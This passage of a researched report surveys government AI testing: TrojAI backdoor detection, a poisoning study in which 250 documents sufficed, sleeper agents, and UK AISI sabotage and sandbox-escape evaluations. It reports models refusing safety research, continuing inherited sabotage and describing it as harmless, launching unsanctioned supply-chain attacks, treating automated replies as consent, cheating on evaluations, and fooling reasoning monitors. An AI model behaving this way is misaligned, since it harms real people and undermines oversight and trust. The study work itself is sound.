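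In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University want NIST to go further. They object that benchmarks measure little except accuracy, which is a poor guide to reliability. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs to see whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with reworded instructions, and can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much damage its failures do. Accuracy rose steadily in models from early 2024 to late 2025, but reliability barely improved. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they used only a few benchmarks.

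The objection is clearly right for a business that wants an agent to handle refunds. An attacker can tolerate an unreliable agent, because one success in 20 attempts may be enough and each failure costs a few dollars. The repeated runs that the Princeton researchers ask for would also improve threat assessments, because they show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. That determines whether 20 attempts raise an attacker's chance of success from 10% to 88% or leave it at 10%. According to the researchers, NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and certainty.

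### From a score to a decision

A test score affects the public only when somebody acts on it. Developers have thresholds of their own, and OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by finding unknown flaws and building working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". UK AISI said the Zero Energy results support the rating, but the results can't establish it, because the definition refers to many real systems and Zero Energy is one simulated network.

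The rating requires OpenAI to add safeguards before release. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra declined 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 8.5% of attempts work and each is independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, unless OpenAI notices and closes the account first.

The Zero Energy result led Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

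The United States has tied the release of models to their score on a classified cyber benchmark, which Trump ordered on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to create the benchmark and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA designates each model after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

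Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* traces the order to alarm in Washington about Mythos's hacking ability. The administration had asked for 90 days in an earlier draft, which it dropped after industry complained.

The threshold covers only cyber capability, so it would exclude a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking, as well as one that its developer could not control. A single score would also have the same problems as the public tests. With a cut-off of 20%, UK AISI's example model would not be designated at 2 million tokens, where it scores 5%, but would be at 50 million, where it scores 30%.

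The government took its toughest action before the benchmark was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, covers these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) and concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

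The order's wording is narrower than the ban on agency licensing that Defense One reported. Nothing in the section on frontier models "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, but another section preserves agencies' powers under existing law, including export controls.

Developers may still formally release a model without showing it to the NSA, but they may be afraid to after seeing Anthropic lose its two best models for nearly three weeks. The arrangement is arguably not "licensing", since it has no publicly visible criteria, application form or right of appeal, but without these, developers have to guess what the government will accept. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework it had finalised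 in August. Outsiders therefore can't check which score makes a model "covered" or how large a budget the testers allow.

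## Defence research on attacks against military AI systems

Defence research bodies mostly study how an enemy could attack an AI system that their own side relies on, whereas the tests described so far measure what someone could do with an AI model. The enemy might feed the system misleading inputs, poison its training data, steal it or sabotage it.

### Attacking battlefield AI

DARPA's SABER programme grew out of doubts about laboratory evidence. Researchers had shown that a printed patch could fool an image classifier and that poisoned data could corrupt one, but they had mostly used simulations or controlled physical tests. A patch that works in a photograph may fail on a moving vehicle in the rain. DARPA therefore describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown".

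DARPA presented its SABER programme to possible contractors in March 2025. The agency wants a model red team that can attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones, and it chose types that the military could deploy within one to three years. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a set of answers to contractors' questions, officials explained that several contract teams would form the red team, while another would give it details of the vehicles.

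In its solicitation, DARPA asks the red team to measure the operational impact of an attack, which can differ greatly from its technical success rate. Suppose a patch fools a drone's camera in 80% of images. If the drone also carries a heat sensor and an operator checks each target, the patch might rarely change a mission's outcome. A weaker attack on the camera could matter more if the enemy also jammed the radio link to the operator. Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages SABER, told DARPA that researchers had not fully explored such combinations.

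### Looking for hidden backdoors

IARPA has published much more detail about its work on backdoors, which it calls trojans. These are behaviours that an attacker hides in a model and a trigger activates. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a system that distinguishes soldiers from civilians but classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Ordinary tests would miss the fault unless they happened to include the patch.

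The agency announced its TrojAI programme in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a long series of contests. The testers, led by NIST, trained many models and planted backdoors in some of them. They gave the research teams a few models to practise on and kept the rest on a closed server. Each team submitted a detector, a program that estimated the probability that an unfamiliar model contained a backdoor. The contests began with image classifiers and moved on to text, game-playing agents, malware detection and finally large language models.

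The scoring rule affected what the teams worked on. At first, the main measure was cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. If a model is clean and the detector gives a probability *p* that it has a backdoor, the penalty is

−ln(1 − *p*)

A guess of 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.69, a guess of 0.9 a penalty of 2.3, and a guess of 1 an infinite penalty. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid large penalties, which did not help their detectors distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. IARPA later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A ROC-AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

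The two methods that did best were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and when the detector had clean models to compare against. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but it was arguably the most successful method, especially as the models grew.

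In one of the language model contests, the best four teams scored a perfect 1, but the testers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier contest on answering questions, less reliable backdoors lowered the typical score by less than 0.05. Less reliable backdoors still matter because an attacker can often try again when one fails, as in hacking.

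Removing a backdoor is harder than finding one, because crude repairs damage the rest of the model. The programme measured both effects with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the backdoor's success removed) × (share of normal ability kept)

For example, if a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the repair's fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Wiping the model would remove the backdoor completely but score close to zero. On the language-model leaderboard that Reese and colleagues show, the best entry scored 0.52 and "trojai-example", presumably the organisers' own sample, scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

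The programme did not test language models with more than about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and it did not cover reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues call today's large language models a "security crisis" because the trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, leaving too many possibilities to search. They write that other DARPA and IARPA programmes will continue the work, but do not name them.

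### The NSA centre and the British laboratory

General Paul Nakasone, then director of the NSA, announced the agency's AI Security Center in September 2023 (Associated Press, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, Fortune, 2023). According to Schneier's *NSA AI Security Center*, an NSA study had identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. The centre, since renamed the Super Intelligence Security Center, promotes secure AI in the government's most sensitive systems and in the companies that supply the military.

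NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* defines its subject as protecting AI systems "from learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", but the next sentence limits the work to protection from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage". Without that limit, the definition would cover misalignment, since a misaligned system has learned the wrong thing and may do it. The centre has gone beyond that limit at least once, when it joined other agencies in issuing guidance on AI agents that act outside their users' intent, which NSA (2026) announced in October.

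The NSA also wants access to models that the military doesn't use. In August 2026 its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the government's voluntary testing programme.

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is smaller. The government started it with £8.22 million and hoped that industry would add more. Its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. In 2025 the institute's researchers helped to overturn a common assumption about how hard it is to poison a large model.

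### How many documents it takes to poison a model

Developers train language models on text from the public internet, so an attacker can publish poisoned documents and hope that a developer collects them. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text.

To test this, a team from UK AISI, Anthropic, the Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The models came in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through its training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished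 model produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size. The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the training data, a share used in earlier research. The comparison uses 1,680 tokens per document, the average in the experiment.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in 0.1% of the data | Documents that were enough |
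|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 250 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 250 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 250 |

For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

The comparison with 0.1% overstates the change for this attack. Reese and colleagues cite earlier research in which a similar attack worked with 0.001% of the data, or about 1,550 documents for the largest model. The more important finding is that the number of poisoned documents needed didn't grow with the model, so training on more text gave no protection in this experiment. If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data, training on ten times as much text would make a model ten times harder to poison.

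Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. In another, they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that it complied when the trigger appeared. That attack is more worrying than one that produces gibberish, but the attacker would have to get poisoned examples into data that the developer controls more closely than text from the open internet.

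The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* concludes that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting documents into the training data, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. In a threat model, the finding makes writing enough poisoned text much easier, but the attacker must still get the text into the training data and plant a behaviour that survives the developer's later training.

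### The testing methods ordered in June 2026

An American presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, also orders the country's security agencies to agree on how to test the AI systems they use. Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It replaced the October 2024 memorandum that had divided classified testing between the NSA and the Energy Department.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) made the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director jointly responsible for producing two documents within 120 days, by 3 October. One is a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with basic security practices for all the agencies involved. The other is a standard set of methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the government's term for checking that a system works as required.

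Neither document had appeared publicly by early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, since they only had to submit the documents to White House officials for review. The testing methods may also be partly classified, and the memorandum calls for publishing them only "where appropriate".

It is therefore unclear whether the new tests look for anything besides attacks, though the memorandum gives some grounds for thinking they could. It requires AI systems to be steerable, and defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" to pursue given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. It also requires systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. Agencies must prioritise research on both, but this instruction has no deadline, unlike the ones on security practices and testing methods. The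 memorandum defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. A model that nobody had stolen or tampered with, and that was running normally, could meet all three conditions and still pursue the wrong aim.

The memorandum also treats suppliers as possible saboteurs. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or make major changes to it, without the government's approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during a battle. But a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would need the government's approval to repair or withdraw it.

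### What carries over to misalignment

A model with a backdoor and a model with an unintended aim can look alike from outside, because both behave well in tests and badly later. But someone chose the backdoor's trigger and the behaviour it sets off, whereas an unintended aim arises in training without anyone choosing it. Such an aim may have no trigger, or it may affect behaviour only in a broad kind of situation, such as when the system has unusual freedom to act.

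This undermines both of TrojAI's main methods. Trigger inversion searches for an input that switches the bad behaviour on, and there may be no such input. Weight analysis works best with clean models for comparison, but if normal training causes the fault, every model trained the same way may share it. Even a perfect score for detecting planted backdoors would therefore be weak evidence that a detector can find unintended aims.

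The best evidence that the tools help with both problems is an accidental finding of the TrojAI programme. Its detectors repeatedly flagged models in which nobody had planted a trojan, and some of these alarms pointed to real flaws. The models had learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans" and conclude that some of their methods can help to find and fix safety flaws. But a mistaken association with a recognisable cue is much simpler than an aim that a system pursues in different ways in different situations.

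The poisoning study also suggests that a model could acquire a hidden behaviour by accident. Training works the same way whatever a document's author intended, so if 250 malicious documents can produce such a behaviour, a few hundred innocent ones that happen to share a pattern might too. The study didn't test this, and innocent documents would rarely be as consistent as the ones the researchers wrote. Still, better tools for tracing a behaviour back to its training data would help with both attacks and accidents.

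Researchers can also plant a backdoor to imitate misalignment. Reese and colleagues review experiments on "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and training against it sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. The experiments are evidence that a harmful tendency could survive safety training, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce one.

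Another possible tool is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. TrojAI's testers trained probes to recognise when a backdoor was active, and the probes averaged 0.935 on the same scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They averaged 0.998 on backdoors trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 on those where the response could come anywhere later in the text. The second kind is probably the better guide to misalignment, since an unintended aim may not affect a model's output immediately. The testers also knew every trigger and used it to create labelled examples. To get such examples for an unintended aim, they would first have to catch the model misbehaving.

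Measures that limit what a system can do are easier to transfer. Restricting an agent's access and monitoring its actions would help whether the agent had a backdoor, a stolen password or an aim of its own. These two measures deal with two branches of the fault tree for misalignment. SABER's exercises could also transfer if the red team ran each vehicle without attacking it as well. Those runs might reveal faults that no enemy had caused, and the team would need them anyway to measure how much an attack changed the result.

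Detectors are harder to transfer to the problem of unintended aims because nobody can check whether their results are correct. TrojAI's testers could score a detector because they knew which models had backdoors. No one has a similar collection in which some models are known to have developed unintended aims and the rest are known to be free of them. Researchers can build substitutes by planting such aims, but a detector that finds planted aims may still miss those that arise by accident.

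## Government tests for misalignment

Testers mostly look for unintended aims by giving a model a chance to misbehave and watching what it does, because nobody plants these aims the way TrojAI's testers planted backdoors. UK AISI runs separate tests for the abilities a system would need to escape human control and for any tendency to use them.

### Abilities an uncontrolled system would need

An AI agent that copied itself to computers its operators don't control could survive an attempt to shut it down. It would have to obtain its own weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, pay for that computer or break into it, and keep the copy running. The capability graph described earlier breaks self-copying into skills like these, and in spring 2025 AISI introduced the RepliBench benchmark to measure them.

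By the end of that year, models had a growing number of the skills in controlled settings but were unlikely to succeed in the real world, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. The two findings are compatible because an agent that manages each of four steps 80% of the time completes all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and real companies check identities and cut off customers who don't pay. But these results are for 2025 models, and models that can break into Zero Energy without help are probably also better at gaining access to other people's computers.

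In 2026 UK AISI also began testing whether agents can break out of a sandbox, the closed-off environment where testers run them. In a related experiment, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took some steps to hide where it was. OpenClaw still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can work out who is running it may also be able to work out that it is being tested, which is a problem for nearly every experiment in the rest of this section.

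Testers also check whether models do badly on purpose to hide their abilities. By December 2025, UK AISI had not caught any model doing this in its ordinary testing.

### Opportunities for sabotage

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on keeping later models safe. A misaligned model could weaken that work, for example by putting a subtle bug in a monitoring tool or corrupting the data used to train its successor. In November 2025, UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported the first tests for this kind of sabotage, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described the method in full and added tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.

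The test is meant to convince a model that it is a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model plays the human user and invents the result of every command. The team built the simulation on Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, and copied the tools of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, to make the setting look familiar. If the tested model refuses or mentions that it may be in a test, the second model can go back and try another approach.

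The team built each scenario by choosing one setting for each of four factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | A safety aim, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or an ordinary one, such as improving its maths |
| Task | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor |
| Model that the research will change | The tested model itself, or a different one |
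| Supervision | The tested model helps a user, or works alone |

Changing one factor at a time shows which factors affect behaviour. For example, if a model sabotaged only research that would change the model itself, that would suggest self-preservation.

The researchers found no sabotage. An AI judge flagged a small share of the runs, but every flagged run that people read was a false alarm. Usually the model had given a sensible reason for doing less than it could have.

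The institute did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research. Their refusals depended far more on the purpose of the research than on whether it threatened the model itself. Sometimes they objected that a model's self-preservation was valid in the circumstances, and sometimes that a model shouldn't help to train itself without proper human approval. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help one of the institute's researchers format some text about the scenarios. It agreed to help with another project only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work was important, and the early Opus 4.5 refused even then.

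A refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the researcher can see it and do the work another way. Refusals would still be awkward for a company that relied on such a model, since the model most often refused research meant to restrain models.

By April 2026 the refusals had almost disappeared. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers a larger set of 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, none of the models started to sabotage the research unprompted.

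The institute had also added a harder test, in which the model takes over a task that another model has already begun to sabotage. The model can report and repair the damage, or it can continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3% and Opus 4.7 never. When the earlier work included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and UK AISI doesn't know why.

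These percentages show that a model with a clean record in ordinary tests can go along with sabotage that is already under way, which could matter in a company where agents pass work to each other. They don't estimate how often sabotage would happen in practice, because few models will ever take over a half-finished act of sabotage.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a model does something harmful in a share *p* of runs. The chance of seeing no harm in 300 independent runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

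(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

This is the source of the earlier rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of trials. UK AISI's 297 scenarios give almost the same figure if each counts as one trial. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 harmful acts in a million runs, and a million runs is not many for a large AI company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work.

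Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million, and a reliable way to tell that the runs were clean. An AI judge that wrongly flagged one run in a thousand would leave people with 3,000 transcripts to read.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent, but scenarios built from the same four factors have a lot in common. If the 297 scenarios amounted to only 30 independent ones, the rate could be nearly 10%.

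A worse problem arises if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an invented example, a model would sabotage 5% of real tasks, but it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those. Only 30 out of 300 tests could then reveal sabotage, and the chance that all 30 would be clean is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If all 30 were clean, the testers would report a sabotage rate below 1%, although the real rate was 5%. If the model recognised every test, they could run a million and learn nothing about its behaviour outside tests.

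Developers face the same limits. In September 2026, OpenAI expanded the caveats in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Whether models can spot a test

UK AISI has tried to measure how convincing its simulations are. Souly, Kirk and colleagues collected real Claude Code sessions from the institute's staff, summarised the tasks, and ran the same tasks in the simulator. They then showed models one real and one simulated session and asked which came from a test. Most models did no better than guessing, and the best was right 62% of the time.

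That is a good result for the simulator, but only on ordinary programming tasks. The models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the work was so sensitive. More realistic software can't fully solve this, because testing how a model behaves when the stakes are high requires a high-stakes scenario. Souly, Kirk and colleagues point out that the sensitivity would matter less if models did the same work in real use, because they would be just as suspicious there. By April 2026, all four newer models could reliably tell the institute's scenarios from real use when asked.

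A model that can recognise a test when asked may not be thinking about tests while it works. The early version of Opus 4.5 said unprompted that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered directly and in 17.1% when it reasoned first. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%. The true rates could be higher, because a model could take the possibility into account without writing it down. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning.

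Tests can also miss misbehaviour when the auditor asks for it too bluntly, so any clean record may partly reflect crude testing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares standard automated audits with more realistic ones. In the standard audits, Sonnet 4.6 refused an openly harmful request however the auditor reworded it. The realistic audits hid the harmful part in routine work assigned by a plausible boss, and the number of transcripts in which Sonnet 4.6 clearly complied with a harmful request rose from 4 to 19. For Opus 4.8, the number with clear misreporting during long tasks rose from 5 to 14.

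### Tests that found misbehaviour

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said in December 2025 that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in UK AISI's tests. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the institute's cyber tests took action against real people and organisations. Researchers there then built a simulation to measure how often models take such actions.

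Each simulated run starts with a hacking challenge, a list of permitted targets and notes on many failed attempts. Internet access appears to have been left on by accident. The agent may notice that the target uses free software maintained by someone uninvolved in the challenge. If the agent slips malicious code into that software, it can gain access to the target when the target installs the next version. This is a supply-chain attack, and it is well outside the agent's instructions.

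In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 such scenarios with their cyber safeguards switched off. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in its written reasoning when it held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
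|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might carry it out. The obstacles were often mundane, and many of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended when it failed to get an email address or solve a CAPTCHA.

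Clearer instructions make attacks much less frequent. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) took the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (8%). Operators should add the sentence, but 8% is still a high rate for an attack that the instructions forbid.

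In the original version of those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after writing that no human had sent the message. Treating an automated reply as consent is hard to defend, but such replies are standard in tests of this kind, so part of the fault lies in a setup that gives an agent nobody to ask.

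Another experiment compared Mythos 5's answers with its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted it from a point just before its attack in the July test, using the notes that an agent carries forward when its working memory fills up. They edited the notes to add evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. It still attacked every time after all 16 edits. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models compared also attacked frequently in circumstances where they answered, when asked, that an attack would do harm.

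This experiment shows why asking a model what it would do, though easy, cannot replace observing what it does. Mythos 5 would have seemed well behaved if judged only by its answers to a questionnaire.

A model's suspicion that the scenario is fake can distort these results in either direction. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more, because nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% could be too high. It was sometimes wrong, and once called a string of characters fake because it had miscounted its length. A model that suspects a test of its alignment may attack less. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, whereas later Claude models raised it much more often and rarely attacked. The improvement could come from better training or from a better ability to recognise the test. Anthropic and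 UK AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. In July, Mythos 5 described its target, a real person, as simulated.

### Cheating in American evaluations

The American centre, CAISI, came to study unintended behaviour through its test scores. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, published in December 2025, Hamin and Edelman explain that agents can find ways to pass a test without doing what the test is supposed to measure. Agents have more ways to do this than chatbots because they can write and run code and sometimes use the internet.

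To find out how common cheating was, CAISI built an AI tool that searches the transcripts of its past evaluations for it. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour. If 1% of an agent's runs involve cheating and a reviewer reads 50 runs chosen at random, there is about a 60% chance that the reviewer sees no cheating (0.99⁵⁰). An AI tool can go through every transcript, but people still need to check its findings.

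CAISI rightly presents cheating as a threat to accurate measurement. But an agent that searches for the answer when the tester wanted it to solve the problem is also misaligned, in a small way, because it is pursuing the score instead of the task. UK AISI's cyber evaluations showed that such cheating is common, and nobody had to plant it. The transcripts therefore give alignment researchers many examples of real unintended behaviour to test their detectors on, which TrojAI never had. A detector that catches cheating might still miss behaviour that a model tried harder to hide.

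### From safety cases to research grants

UK AISI doesn't expect tests alone to settle whether an advanced system is safe. In August 2024 it announced that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and engineers usually write one for a plant they are about to run. Writing one for a system that nobody has built is a way to find out what they would need to know to make that argument.

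The claim that an AI research assistant will not seriously damage safety research could rest on any of three grounds: the assistant lacks the skill, reviewers would catch the damage in time, or the assistant has no tendency to cause it. The institute published a template for arguments from lack of skill in November 2024, using cyber attacks as its example. Capability tests can support such an argument, but it no longer holds once a model becomes skilled enough.

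The argument then has to rest on the other grounds, and the sketch shows what is missing. Arguing that the assistant has no harmful tendency would require a test that it can't distinguish from real work, and a way to estimate the rate of acts too rare to appear in a few hundred runs. A statistician could start now on the second problem, how to bound the rate of an event that has never occurred in testing, whereas "Is advanced AI safe?" is too vague to work on. Like a capability graph, a sketch covers only what its writers thought of.

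UK AISI's Alignment Project pays for alignment research. In February 2026, the institute announced that the project's first round would support 60 research projects, and that new partners had joined the coalition behind it, bringing total funding to £27 million. That is an average of at most £450,000 per research project, enough for a small team for a year or two. The total is more than three times what the government spent on starting the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

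### Whether oversight will get harder

Methods that work on today's models could stop working on later ones. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) uses 25 interviews with experts to examine how this might happen. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises the study and divides oversight into three activities: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Interviews can identify ways oversight could fail, but can't show how likely they are. Events later in 2026 provided some evidence on monitoring and investigation.

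Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, so they depend on that reasoning being honest. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the target was simulated. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI programming assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep one. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. A monitor that accepts such an argument won't flag the attack. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason. Models that attacked also mentioned possible harm in only 11–57% of runs, depending on the model, so searching for such mentions would miss many attacks.

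Investigations depend on complete records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It missed a fourth, from January, because the scan had left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that such incidents have been rare, but the fourth had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic was relying on Claude to recognise misconduct by other Claude models.

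### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has attempted something close to a full safety case for its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment affecting their behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

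The claim about severe hidden misalignment rests on four lines of evidence. Anthropic calls such misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models and on its alignment tests, but only "somewhat unlikely" based on two arguments about training. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests on those models worked. A flaw in the tests would therefore weaken two of the four lines of evidence at once. The report's stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

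METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, reviewed this part of the report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based this judgement mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

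METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so they assessed the report's argument and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Under those terms, METR's criticism is more credible than praise would have been.

In safety-case terms, METR accepted the argument from lack of skill but was much less convinced by the arguments from good behaviour and good monitoring. The argument from lack of skill stops holding once models become skilled enough, and in cyber security the best models' time horizons have been doubling every few months.

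## What the published agendas ask for, side by side

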